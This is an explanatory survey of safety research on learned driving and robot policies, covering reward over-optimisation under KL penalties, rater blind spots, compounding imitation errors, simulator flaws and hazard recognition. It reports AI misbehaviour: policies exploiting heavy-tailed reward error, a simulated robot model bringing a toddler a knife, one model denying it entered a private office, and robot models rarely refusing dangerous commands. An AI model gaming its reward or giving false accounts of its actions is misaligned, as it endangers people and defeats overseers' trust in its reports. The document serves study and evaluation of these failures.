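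*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when a KL penalty fails completely. It treats the learned reward as the sum of the true value and an error. Whether the penalty fails completely depends on how often extreme values occur. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

If the learned reward has a heavy upper tail under the starting policy, another policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. It does this by very occasionally producing an output with an enormous score. If the true value has a light tail, such a policy is hardly better than the starting one, because nearly all of its extra reward is error. This result holds even if the error depends on the true value.

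A reassuring theorem shows that if the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes the average true value grow without limit.

Neither theorem applies neatly to robots. The version of the first that covers trained policies assumes that each action has only one possible result and that the reward depends only on the final state. These assumptions fit a language model adding words to a text, but a robot's action can have different results by chance. The second theorem assumes independence, which Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate.

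They also tested two open-source reward models for language and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for high-scoring strings, the best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the original model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, so the penalty would work very well here. A dangerous movement may be much easier to reach than a nonsense string, because it can differ from a normal movement by only half a metre or half a second.

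### How bad is a crash?

A developer can rule out the heavy-tail problem by putting an upper limit on the reward. Penalties for accidents can still be very large, because only the upper tail matters for the theorem. The Rater Feedback Score, however, has limits at both ends. If all the rated paths turn left and the model turns right, its plan gets the minimum score of 4. A plan that hits a pedestrian cannot score below 4 either, so a crash can lower the score by at most 6 points.

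Pairwise comparisons have no such limits, but they measure large gaps poorly. Suppose a safe path is worth 0 and a crash is worth −10. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater prefers the crash with probability 1/(1 + e^10), or about once in 22,000 comparisons. If the crash is worth −1,000, the rater effectively never prefers it. To rule out −10 with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 66,000 comparisons between a crash and a safe path, with the safe path preferred every time.

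Whether a crash scores −10 or −1,000 can change what the policy should do. Suppose driving faster earns 0.01 points per trip and adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash. At −10, the expected loss is 0.001, so the policy should speed up. At −1,000, the expected loss is 0.1, ten times the gain, so it should not. The choice changes at −100, and ordinary preference data provides little evidence of whether a crash should score above or below that.

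Real raters also make mistakes. If they choose the wrong clip 1% of the time, the best-fitting reward gap between the crash and the safe path is ln(99), or about 4.6 points, however severe the crash.

If raters never disagree about which of two behaviours is better, a larger gap between the two rewards always fits the data slightly better, so the data alone set no finite value for the gap. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) adds a training term that penalises large rewards. This is sensible for stability, but the strength of that term then partly determines how heavily the learned reward penalises a crash.

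The formula measures how consistently people choose one option over another, not how much the choice matters. If everyone preferred a path with slightly smoother steering, the fitted reward gap would be large even though the difference is minor.

It might help to have raters compare outcomes closer in severity, such as a crash with a scrape and a scrape with a near miss. When two outcomes are 2 points apart, raters pick the worse one about 12% of the time, which is easy to measure. Five such steps add up to 10 points, but reaching 1,000 would take 500 steps. Researchers could also ask people directly how much extra crash risk they would accept for a faster trip, though a clip shows one outcome and not a probability. It seems simpler for an engineer to set the crash penalty by hand and use ratings for the rest.

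### Can raters see the danger?

In the cases so far, the raters could at least recognise a crash. Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026) tested this ability with 21 people in *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*. The participants watched pairs of short, simplified animations of a traffic scene from above and chose the better of two paths.

All 21 people rejected a path that hit a car and another that drove over a walkway. In the pedestrian scene, 20 of 21 chose the safe path. But 7 of the 20 people who answered the cyclist question chose the path that hit the cyclist. Pohl and colleagues think these people probably did not notice the cyclist, who was hard to see in the drawing. That seems right, since the colliding path was also longer and had no obvious advantage.

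A reward model that fitted these votes exactly would penalize hitting the cyclist by ln(13/7), or about 0.6 points. More votes of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise.

This study is small and uses crude pictures. Waymo's raters see far more, including camera footage and the recorded movements of everyone nearby. But those recordings show how people reacted to the path the car actually took, so a rater judging a different path has to guess whether, for example, a cyclist would have braked or swerved. Some physical risks also depend on things that are hard to see in any clip, such as how hard a gripper is squeezing or how much grip a tyre has left.

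### Adding reasons, model judges and rules

Asking raters for their reasons can get more information from each judgement. Nayak and colleagues collected 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road robot, tagged with reasons such as "safe clearance" and "shorter path". They trained a reward model to predict both the choices and the tags. They then added its output, at one of two weights, to a task reward that already penalised collisions heavily, so the raters did not have to establish how bad a collision was.

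At the lower weight, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 66.7% of runs when the reward model learned from choices alone, and in 73.3% when it also learned from reasons. Adding the penalty on large rewards to the reasons raised this to 78.3%. At the higher weight, the penalty did better without reasons (81.7%) than with them (73.3%), though the combination kept the robot slightly further from obstacles. Reasons seem to help, but with so few comparisons and only four test scenes, it isn't clear that they help more than ordinary regularisation.

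Another option is to replace the human raters with a vision-language model, which can score far more paths. In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to read a front-camera image and a proposed path, reason in words, and output several scores. Its training labels came from simulator rules and, for traffic law, from a larger vision-language model.

On a test set of 5,000 samples, it judged collisions correctly 80.6% of the time and drivable area 81.2% of the time. The general-purpose models in the comparison scored between 30% and 64% on collisions. It scored 97.6% on legality, but the answers counted as correct came from the larger model, so this figure measures agreement between the two models.

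Chen and colleagues then used the scores as a reward and tested the resulting policies in closed loop on Bench2Drive:

| Reward in training | Driving score | Success rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| Learned | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Rules | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Rules plus learned legality and command-following | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

A judge that was wrong about one collision in five still produced a large improvement, despite having no training data from this simulator. This makes sense if most of its errors are random. Errors that cluster in one kind of scene, such as cyclists at dusk, would be more dangerous and would not show up in the overall accuracy figure. Rules did better than the learned reward where both were available, and the best result came from using the judge only for what the rules did not cover. All three rewards made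 the ride much less comfortable.

NVIDIA researchers divide the work differently. In Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, a vision-language model looks at the scene and decides which of seven rules are relevant, and ordinary software computes the rules:

score = Σ g · w · s / Σ g · w

Each s is a rule's score, w is the rule's usual weight, and g is the model's estimate of how relevant the rule is, from 0 to 1. When a car crosses into the opposite lane to get round a construction zone, the model can switch off the lane-keeping rule and leave the others on.

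To train and test DriveJudge, people judged whether human driving was reasonable in clips that had scored badly on the fixed rules. DriveJudge's verdicts matched theirs on 84.0% of test clips, while approving every clip would have matched on 76.7%. A fairer measure is how often a randomly chosen reasonable clip scores higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one, which was 78.9% for DriveJudge, 57.7% for the fixed rules and 50% for guessing. In a separate test with pairs of paths, DriveJudge's choice matched people's preference 82.8% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the fixed rules.

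These are big improvements in matching human opinion. Sun and colleagues have not yet used the score as a training reward or tested it in closed loop. If they did, they would need to account for dangers that people miss. When people call a clip reasonable but a rule gives it a low score, the training data mark that rule as irrelevant to the scene. This is right for the construction zone. But if the people overlooked a cyclist, as a third of Pohl and colleagues' participants apparently did, the model learns to switch off the rule that detected the danger. A developer could avoid this by never letting the model switch off the collision rules.

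## Why do errors grow once the model's actions change what it sees?

Most of the ratings and rules described so far apply to paths that start from recorded scenes. Once a model is driving, its own steering affects what the cameras see next, and within seconds the car can be in a position that no recording contains. This kind of difference between the situations a model trained on and those it encounters is called a distribution shift.

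For robots and cars, the shift can come from the policy or from the world. A policy that copies an expert slightly wrong drifts off the expert's course and must then act from positions the expert never faced. The world changes when a new object appears on the table, the rain gets heavier, or a car enters a city with unfamiliar road markings. A policy that doesn't drift could still fail on an unfamiliar object, so the two problems need different remedies.

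### How small mistakes add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage that drift can do. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the states that the expert visits, the policy picks a different action from the expert's with average probability ε. The chance that it makes any mistake during the task is then at most Tε. After the first mistake, it may be in states that the training data never covered, so the proof assumes the worst, which is a cost of 1 on every step. That adds up to at most T, and therefore

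extra cost ≤ Tε · T = T²ε

With ε at 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 10 units of cost. With 200 steps it is 40.

A policy can reach this bound. For example, over 100-step runs, a policy might go wrong on the first step of one run in ten, never recover, and otherwise copy the expert perfectly. Its average error rate in the expert's states is 0.1/100, or 0.001, and its average cost is 0.1 × 100, or 10. A policy that instead makes mistakes at a constant rate of 0.001 per step, and also never recovers, has an average cost of about 4.9. A test on recorded demonstrations would give both policies the same score, 99.9% accuracy.

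### Letting the expert correct the policy

The proof assumes that the policy never recovers, but a driver who drifts towards the kerb can usually steer back. But good drivers rarely drift, so their demonstrations contain few examples of recovery. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation), which collects the missing examples.

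In the first round, the expert acts and the policy learns to imitate it. In the next round, the policy acts, and the expert labels each state the policy reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The policy then retrains on both the old and new examples. After several rounds, the version that does best on a validation test becomes the final policy.

The policy now trains on states that it reaches itself, so ε can measure its error rate there. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To find the bound, Ross and colleagues compare hybrids in which the policy acts for the first few steps and the expert finishes the task. Each extra step given to the policy adds at most u times its chance of a mistake on that step. Over the whole task, this gives

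extra cost ≤ uTε

If u is 1 and the other numbers stay the same, the bound is 0.1 instead of 10. DAgger's full guarantee is somewhat weaker. It adds a constant that does not grow with T but could exceed 0.1, and its ε is the lowest error a single policy could achieve on the states from all the rounds.

For safety, the important quantity is u. It is small after a drift of ten centimetres, because an expert can recover in a few steps. But if a wrong action puts the car in front of a lorry, the expert may be unable to prevent the crash. Then u can be as large as T, which brings back the quadratic bound, so the guarantee is weakest for the most serious mistakes.

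When a robot starts to make a mistake, operators at Physical Intelligence take over, which provides much the same kind of data as DAgger. People who take over from an automated car also provide this kind of data, but only after the car gets into trouble.

### Why continuous actions are harder to imitate

The bounds above treat every action as either right or wrong, which suits a language model that picks one token at a time. Dylan Foster and colleagues published a more favourable result for such models in 2024, described in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025). If a model trains with log loss, the usual training objective for text, longer tasks may not make imitation worse.

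Roughly, log loss measures how well the policy predicts whole demonstrations, so a policy trained on enough of them is unlikely to depart from the expert at any point. If the chance of a departure is δ and failing the task loses at most R in reward, the policy's average reward is at most δR below the expert's, however many steps the task has.

This argument doesn't work for a steering angle. A policy that is always within a hundredth of a degree of the expert is an excellent copy, but it almost never matches the expert exactly. If each action is counted as either right or wrong, the policy is wrong at almost every step, so the bounds aren't useful for it.

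Simchowitz and colleagues proved that small continuous errors can grow exponentially, even under conditions that look easy. In their setting, the expert acts smoothly and without randomness. The system is stable, meaning the effect of a small push dies away exponentially, whether or not the expert is controlling it. But the learner does not know the physics and can neither practise nor ask the expert for more help.

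The result covers "simple" policies, whose actions depend smoothly on the current state alone, with any random noise being the same in every state. For some tasks that meet these conditions, every simple policy can end up with an error proportional to at least

1.05^T · (error on the expert's states)

until the error reaches a ceiling. Over 100 steps the factor is about 131, and over 200 steps it is about 17,000.

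The cause is that demonstrations may not reveal which correction is the right one. A one-dimensional example shows how. Let x be the robot's offset from its course and u its correction, and suppose that

next offset = ±1.05 · x + u

where the learner does not know whether the sign is plus or minus. With a plus, the right correction is −1.05x, and with a minus it is +1.05x. The expert stays exactly on course, so the demonstrations look identical either way. Near the course, a smooth policy applies a correction of roughly kx for some number k. The offset is then multiplied at each step by |1.05 + k| if the sign is plus and by |1.05 − k| if it is minus, and at least one of these is 1.05 or more. An error of one millimetre can grow to 13 centimetres in 100 steps.

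This example is unstable when nothing controls it, but the proof builds stable systems with the same problem in higher dimensions. When the system may be unstable, the error on some tasks can double at every step, and no policy that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can avoid this, whatever its design.

In the stable case, more complex policies can avoid this error growth. In the example, a policy that alternates between the two corrections removes the offset within two steps, because one of them must be right. A policy with memory can apply one correction and infer the sign from the result.

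The theorem also does not cover two popular designs. One is a policy that outputs commands in chunks, which cannot react wrongly to its own small errors until a chunk ends. The other is a diffusion policy, which can choose at random between quite different actions, in a way that depends on the state. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of their difficult systems, ordinary imitation performed worse as training went on, even though its error on held-out demonstrations kept falling. Diffusion policies did better, and the error did not grow exponentially when policies output commands in chunks.

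Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that long enough action chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback from the policy. Many robot arms nearly meet this condition, because the model outputs positions for the hand and a fast conventional controller moves the hand there. For other systems, they recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions during demonstrations, so that the data include recoveries. Unlike DAgger, this does not require an expert to label the states the learner reaches, and on a simulated running robot it worked about as well as methods that require such labels.

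Both remedies have drawbacks. A robot that doesn't react to its own small errors during a chunk of actions also doesn't react to a hand that reaches into its path. Adding noise to a driver's steering is fine in a simulator but hard to justify on a public road.

### The same models in open and closed loop

The theorems describe worst cases, so they don't predict how far a particular car will drift. Researchers study that by comparing the same models in open and closed loop. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three driving models, UniAD, VAD and LTF, in 3D reconstructions of recorded streets. In closed loop, they completed on average only 39%, 50% and 65% of their routes, respectively. In open loop, the models predicted about as well from reconstructed images as from real ones, so image quality was not the main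 problem.

Emergencies are even harder for driving models. *LaWanle* (2026) cites an earlier test that used crash scenarios in the style of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, with another vehicle stopped, oncoming or crossing. UniAD collided in 89% of the runs and VAD in 93%.

UniAD's open-loop results give little indication of how errors grow once its actions change what it sees. *DriveMind* (2026) lists UniAD's NavSim score as 83.4, close to the best in that comparison. *PerlAD* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive, UniAD completed only 16% of routes without a violation. The two benchmarks use different roads and scales, so the gap between the scores does not measure the effect of drift.

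Open-loop tests still seem good enough to reject a poor model, but not to choose between two good ones. *DriveE2E* (2025) compares five models in open and closed loop, and the one with the largest open-loop error also drove worst in closed loop. However, VAD had the smallest open-loop error, while UniAD drove best. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, concludes that open-loop scores that include safety rules can predict closed-loop driving better than distance from the human path does, although rankings still sometimes reverse.

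### How much closed-loop training recovers

*OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of DAgger in which the expert is another AI model. This teacher learns by reinforcement learning in a simple simulator that gives it the exact positions of the road and other vehicles instead of camera images. The student, which has only camera images and basic information about its route and motion, then drives in the AlpaSim simulator. From each state the student reaches, the teacher drives on for a few seconds, and the student learns to plan the path the teacher took.

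Da Col and colleagues applied this to two models, LTFv6 and VaVAM, and tested them on 441 held-out 20-second scenes. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays too far from the recorded route. Otherwise, the score depends on progress. For comparison, they gave each model ordinary imitation training on recordings of the same training scenes.

| Model | Open-loop distance from human path | Closed-loop score (0–100) | At-fault collisions |
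|---|---|---|---|
| LTFv6 as released | 4.34 m | 26.5 | 10.2% |
| + imitation | 0.60 m | 12.8 | 26.0% |
| + OPTED | 1.67 m | 41.8 | 23.4% |
| VaVAM as released | 6.78 m | 3.9 | 18.6% |
| + imitation | 4.43 m | 25.2 | 12.8% |
| + OPTED | 6.20 m | 37.1 | 13.5% |

Imitation training brought LTFv6's plans seven times closer to the human path but halved its driving score. OPTED drove much better than LTFv6, even though its plans were further from the human path. The much larger Alpamayo 1.5 did well on both measures, with an open-loop error of only 0.57 metres and a driving score of 55.2, the best of any camera-based model in the comparison.

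OPTED multiplied VaVAM's score by 9.5. Plain imitation alone produced nearly two-thirds of that gain, since VaVAM had to get used to the simulator's images and scenes. Learning to recover from its own drift accounts for at most the rest.

The collision figures are also mixed. LTFv6 caused collisions in more than twice as many scenes after OPTED as before. Da Col and colleagues explain that the measurement stops at a car's first failure, so a car that drives further has more opportunity to crash, and that the distance between collisions stayed about the same. So LTFv6's gain came mainly from leaving the road less often and getting further along the route.

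Lin and colleagues' method adds a trained correction to each plan and picks the most promising result. It raised the overall score of UniAD from 19.4 to 66.4, VAD from 31.9 to 67.0, and LTF from 46.7 to 60.0. The no-collision score improved for UniAD and VAD but fell slightly for LTF, from 71.3 to 70.8. These figures come from the paper's in-domain test, not its separate test on unseen scenes.

PerlAD shows a clearer reduction in collisions. It learns to plan the car's path by imitation and its speed by reinforcement learning, with penalties of 50 for hitting a pedestrian, 30 for a vehicle and 10 for a traffic cone. On ten difficult routes, replacing imitation with reinforcement learning for speed cut collisions from 0.74 to 0.39 per 100 metres. Adding simulated traffic that reacts to the car and better coordination between path and speed lowered the rate to 0.09, which is still almost one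 collision per kilometre.

Closed-loop practice can also require relatively little driving. In a simulator without images, a student trained with OPTED needed about 6,800 drives to reach 95% of the teacher's score, while direct reinforcement learning needed 6.2 million.

### Why ratings of recorded clips miss the new states

Feedback training is meant to change what a policy does, so it can lead the policy into states that imitation would not. When TrajHF makes a car more willing to overtake, the car spends more time in the oncoming lane. A rater who compares two paths from the recorded position behind a cyclist can judge whether to overtake. But nobody has rated what the car should do if an approaching car speeds up when it is halfway past the cyclist, because the car never reached that point in the recording.

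Suppose a state appears in one of every 100,000 recorded clips, but the tuned policy enters it on one trip in 100. A mistake in the learned reward for that state then matters 1,000 times as much in use as it did in training. A dataset of 4,000 clips would have a 96% chance of not including the state at all, and more ratings of the same clips would not help. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that open-loop tests, including those that use Waymo's Rater Feedback Score, cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover from them.

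A KL penalty limits how quickly the policy moves away from familiar behaviour, but small changes add up over a drive. The physics terms in the trajectory formula cancel, so the divergence for a whole drive is the sum of the divergences at each decision, averaged over the states the new policy visits. At 0.01 nats per decision and ten decisions a second, a 20-second drive reaches a divergence of 2 nats, twice the amount that allowed a 9.5% accident rate in the earlier calculation. If training computes the penalty only on recorded scenes, the penalty doesn't measure how behaviour changes in states that only the new policy reaches.

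The obvious remedy is to collect judgements on what the tuned policy does. GRAPE does this by scoring a robot's own attempts, and Physical Intelligence uses labels and corrections. Developers have to keep collecting these judgements as the policy changes, since each version can reach new states. For cars, this mostly means simulation. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes closed-loop testing as the more faithful measure of driving quality, but says it is limited to simulators for safety reasons.

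PerlAD simulates how the car and other traffic move after each decision, but its camera images come only from recordings. Driving improved as the share of training with traffic that reacts to the car rose to about 30%, then levelled off. Gao and colleagues attribute the levelling off to recorded images not covering enough of what the car sees when it drives.

### When the world changes

DAgger and closed-loop training help with drift because they train the policy on the consequences of its own actions. They help much less when the world itself changes. A robot that practises a thousand times in one kitchen learns to recover from many mistakes there, but it never sees the pans in another kitchen. ScaleVLA, which does well under familiar conditions, completed fewer than half as many tasks when its developers altered the objects or surroundings.

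VaVAM shows how an unfamiliar situation can lead to a dangerous movement. Fewer than 1% of the scenes in two of its main driving datasets involve speeds above 50 km/h, compared with 22% of the scenes that Da Col and colleagues used. The model does not receive the car's speed as an input, and on a highway it planned paths that were too slow for the car's current speed. The controller limited how hard the car could brake but not how hard it could turn, so the planned slowdown became a swerve that took the car off the road.

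The team then added a friction circle, a limit on combined braking and turning based on tyre grip. This raised the OPTED version's score from 37.1 to 50.6 without further training. The 13.5-point gain is slightly larger than OPTED's earlier 11.9-point lead over plain imitation. A speed input or more highway data might also have helped, but only if the developers had known that speed was the problem.

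Some skills carry over to new tests. Gao and colleagues tested PerlAD on a separate benchmark of hidden dangers, such as parked cars that block the view and drivers who run red lights. PerlAD scored 86.8 on average, compared with 78.0 for the next best model. The roads were still simulated, and the benchmark included only dangers that its designers thought of.

### When the simulator is wrong

Reinforcement learning in simulation nearly solves the problem of a policy drifting into states its training didn't cover, because the policy practises in the states it reaches. However, the simulator may be inaccurate in those states.

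The first difficulty is image quality, because a reconstruction built from one recorded drive is most accurate near the path of the car that recorded it. Lin and colleagues discard simulated drives that stray too far from that path, and Da Col and colleagues end a scene when the car leaves a corridor around it, because the images become unreliable. Neither method can therefore teach a car much about returning after it drifts far from the recorded path. Da Col and colleagues also keep the image-processing part of their models fixed so that training does not adapt it to flaws in the simulated images.

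Other road users are harder to simulate than streets. In OPTED's tests, they repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, so the at-fault figures leave out impacts from behind. In PerlAD's traffic model, they respond to the car. Gao and colleagues tested this model on 200 cases in which the car braked suddenly or pulled out abruptly. Another vehicle's predicted path ran into the car in 70 cases, compared with at least 147 for the alternatives they tried. Some of those 70 collisions may have been unavoidable, but human drivers would probably have prevented others.

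Some errors in how a simulator models other drivers are more dangerous than others. If simulated drivers never give way, a policy learns to be too timid, which is inconvenient but fairly safe. If they always brake in time, the policy can learn to pull out in front of them because doing so earns a high reward, and it could then cause a crash when a real driver is looking at a phone and doesn't brake.

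Testing in the training simulator will not reveal these errors, because the same errors affect the test. Testing on new scenes can at least show whether the policy has adapted too closely to its training streets. In a public competition, OPTED raised LTFv6's score by 7.1 points on the private scenes, compared with 15.3 on the public test. VaVAM's gain shrank much less, from 33.2 points on the public test to 29.1 on the private scenes. But the competition also runs in AlpaSim, so it cannot show how either model would drive on a real road.

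Simulated driving can still contribute to a claim of strength 3, a statistical bound on the failure rate, but the bound would apply only within that simulator. To extend it to real roads, a developer would also need to know how often cars fail there in ways the simulator does not reproduce.

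## Does teaching a model to follow or refuse instructions make its actions safe?

A robot can do harm by drifting off course during a reasonable task, but also by carrying out a dangerous instruction perfectly, such as placing a power bank on a hot stove. Chatbot developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. An action model built on similar foundations might also refuse them, but it would have to recognise physical danger, and that recognition would have to change how the robot moves.

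### Can models recognise physical danger?

Google DeepMind has tested this since 2025 with the ASIMOV benchmarks. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version and a method for writing robot "constitutions", or lists of safety rules. In this method, a model writes rules against particular undesirable situations and then summarises them, whereas Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics start from abstract principles. Automatic amendments tend to make the rules more general.

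A later version of ASIMOV includes questions about how severe an injury a situation could cause. It also tests whether a model can apply a robot's physical limits. In one example, each arm can carry 10 kg, objects between 10 and 20 kg need both arms, and the robot must not lift anything heavier. The model must point to the objects that meet these constraints. Other questions use video, and in one, the model must identify the last moment at which someone could have prevented an injury.

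In July, Parada (2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. This benchmark is closer to real use than such questions, whose answers do not move a robot. It tests a reasoning model that directs a separate VLA model, and measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

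*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's reasoning model for robots beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. The model also halted a humanoid robot when a person was near and resumed work only once the area was clear. These are claims of better behaviour on a test (strength 1). The announcement also gives an average error of 0.96 seconds when the model locates a critical event in a video, during which a person walking at 1.5 m/s would cover about 1.4 metres.

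In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a newer VLA model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as improving dexterity, reliability and safety. Robot models can also misbehave when someone deliberately manipulates them. *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a reported resistance rate of 99.5% for the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon. Google DeepMind uses several safeguards, which its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares to slices of Swiss cheese because none is a perfect barrier.

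Models recognise some dangers much better than others. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked a general-purpose vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, to judge instructions in simulated household scenes. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, 93% of the hazards to people and about three-quarters of the food and chemical hazards, but none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away a wallet. It also wrongly flagged a third of the safe scenes in the fire category.

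Most of the information about hazards came from the words of the instruction. Given only the instruction, the model caught 92% of hazards, with false alarms in 25% of safe scenes. Adding the image cut false alarms to 14% but lowered the hazards caught to 83%. These instructions usually name the dangerous combination, as in "Place the phone onto the cooktop", but a robot will also meet dangers that nobody mentions. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the researcher Pappas gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but dangerous onto someone's hand.

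### Does that knowledge reach the action?

A model that behaves safely in text can behave unsafely when it controls a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless when the situations were described in text, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much less safely. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the failure rates don't show how often the models would fail in ordinary use.

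Better perception might fix some of those failures, but it would not be enough for OmniVLA, a VLA model with seven billion parameters that steers mobile robots. In *Act on What You See*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) took images recorded by a robot on pavements and used software to replace pedestrians with objects such as bins and traffic cones, in exactly the same places. OmniVLA showed no systematic difference in how it moved around people and objects. It responded to visual contrast, and made wider detours around pedestrians who stood out more from the background.

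Wang and colleagues then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal features. The probes distinguished people from objects, most easily in the middle layers. They also predicted approaching danger with about 74% accuracy, even from the layer that feeds the action head. The information was therefore available, but imitation training had not taught the model to act on it.

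A probe can show that information about danger can be extracted from a network, but this doesn't establish that the network represents danger itself. The probe might pick up something simpler, such as how much of the image a nearby object fills. Its accuracy would also be weaker evidence if most of the test frames had the same label.

The remedy, SALSA, has two training stages. The first uses 26,663 pairs of scenes, with a person in one and an object in the other, and penalises the model unless it keeps at least 15 cm further from the person than from the object. The other stage uses the recordings to check how close the robot will come to an obstacle in the next second. If it will come within 30 cm, the model learns to take a clearer path at 30% of the original speed. If it will come within 15 cm, the model learns to stop, which the human demonstrations almost never show.

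| Training | Near-collisions in 4,902 frames | Correct on person–object pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original OmniVLA | 2,460 | 52.8% |
| + person–object stage only | 2,580 | 96.0% |
| + danger stage only | 1,043 | 36.0% |
| + both stages | 334 | 93.0% |

Teaching the model to treat people differently did not reduce near-collisions. They fell when the training data showed how to respond to danger, and fell most when both stages were used together. The final model gives people only 4.5 cm of extra space on average.

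Most of this evidence is open loop, so a near-collision here means that a planned path passes within 60 cm of something in a recorded laser scan. The tuned model never stopped in this test. Wang and colleagues count that in its favour, but the test doesn't show whether the model learned to stop when it should. On a real four-legged robot, the tuned model had no collisions in 38 trials, while the original model collided in at least a fifth of the trials in every type of scenario. If the trials were independent and had the same collision risk, 38 without a collision would put that risk below about 8% per trial at 95% confidence.

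*Successful but Unsafe* (Pham and Luong, 2026) found that, for robots that navigate by following instructions, depth measurements and recent movements predicted imminent collisions better than signals derived from the policy. Both this result and SALSA's can be right, because those signals may differ from the internal features that SALSA's probes read. The paper also found that safe alternatives close to the policy's preferred action were rare. A small correction would therefore often fail, and the policy would need to learn a substantially different response, as policies do in SALSA's danger stage.

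### When better skills make a robot more dangerous

HazardArena tests robot arms with pairs of scenes that require almost the same movement. In one pair, the task is to put a power bank on a tray in one scene and on a stove in the other. If the robot can do the safe task but doesn't do the dangerous one, lack of skill is unlikely to be the reason.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four VLA models on 1,000 demonstrations of safe tasks. As the models improved at those tasks, they also got better at completing dangerous tasks that were not in the training data. On average, the model π0 completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones.

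Even that figure understates the problem, because a robot can fail to cause harm only because it fumbles at the end. The researchers also recorded how often a robot reached a point where harm was imminent, and π0 did so in 61% of dangerous runs. When the task was to insert an object into a power outlet, the models NORA and VLA-Adapter succeeded in 34% and 36% of runs, but NORA reached the point of imminent harm in 62% of runs, compared with 46% for VLA-Adapter.

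The pattern also appeared in tests on a real robot arm, with 100 trials per instruction and harmless stand-ins, such as a soft mannequin in place of a baby. After training only on safe tasks, π0 completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones.

Nobody had taught these models that any action was forbidden, and in this experiment the general knowledge from their vision-language backbones was not enough to stop them from using a new motor skill dangerously. Chen and colleagues suspect that training on actions suppresses or bypasses this knowledge. Part of their evidence is that Qwen3-VL-32B recognised many of the hazards, but it was a separate judge, and the robot policies' own backbones may have had less of this knowledge.

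### Does the stated reasoning match the movement?

If an action model reliably explains its decisions, a supervisor can catch a bad one by reading the explanation. *SimLingo* (2025) argues that a driving model's ability to answer questions about a scene is useful only if its answers are consistent with its actions.

Alpamayo-R1's developer produced the agreement figures using the same kind of check as the model's consistency reward, so they are weaker evidence than an outside test would be. Even complete agreement would not show that the explanation caused the movement, because a model could produce both from the same image without the path depending on the words. An evaluator could test this by changing "slow down for the cyclist" to "maintain speed" in the explanation and checking whether the planned path changes. If it does not, reading the explanation is a poor way to predict what the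 car will do in an unusual scene.

Robots can also give false accounts of what they have done. In one scenario that Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, despite knowing or suspecting that it had. This suggests that accident investigators should rely on sensor and motor logs and check the model's account against them. The experiment used a general-purpose model and a simulated robot, so it doesn't show how often a driving model's explanations are wrong.

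### Does the model decline a dangerous command?

In September 2026, the evaluation group Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test in which three models controlled a real two-armed robot. The researchers gave each model five dangerous commands, 20 times each, including mixing bleach with ammonia and putting a can of compressed air on a stove. Popular AI (2026) reports in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* that the models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and that 20 of those refusals came from one model refusing one command.

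The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 refused in 20% of trials, GPT-6 Astra in 2%, and MolmoAct2, an open VLA model, in none. Together, the two reports imply that Fable refused one of the five commands every time and never explicitly refused the other four, so its 20% refusal rate is not its chance of refusing any particular dangerous command.

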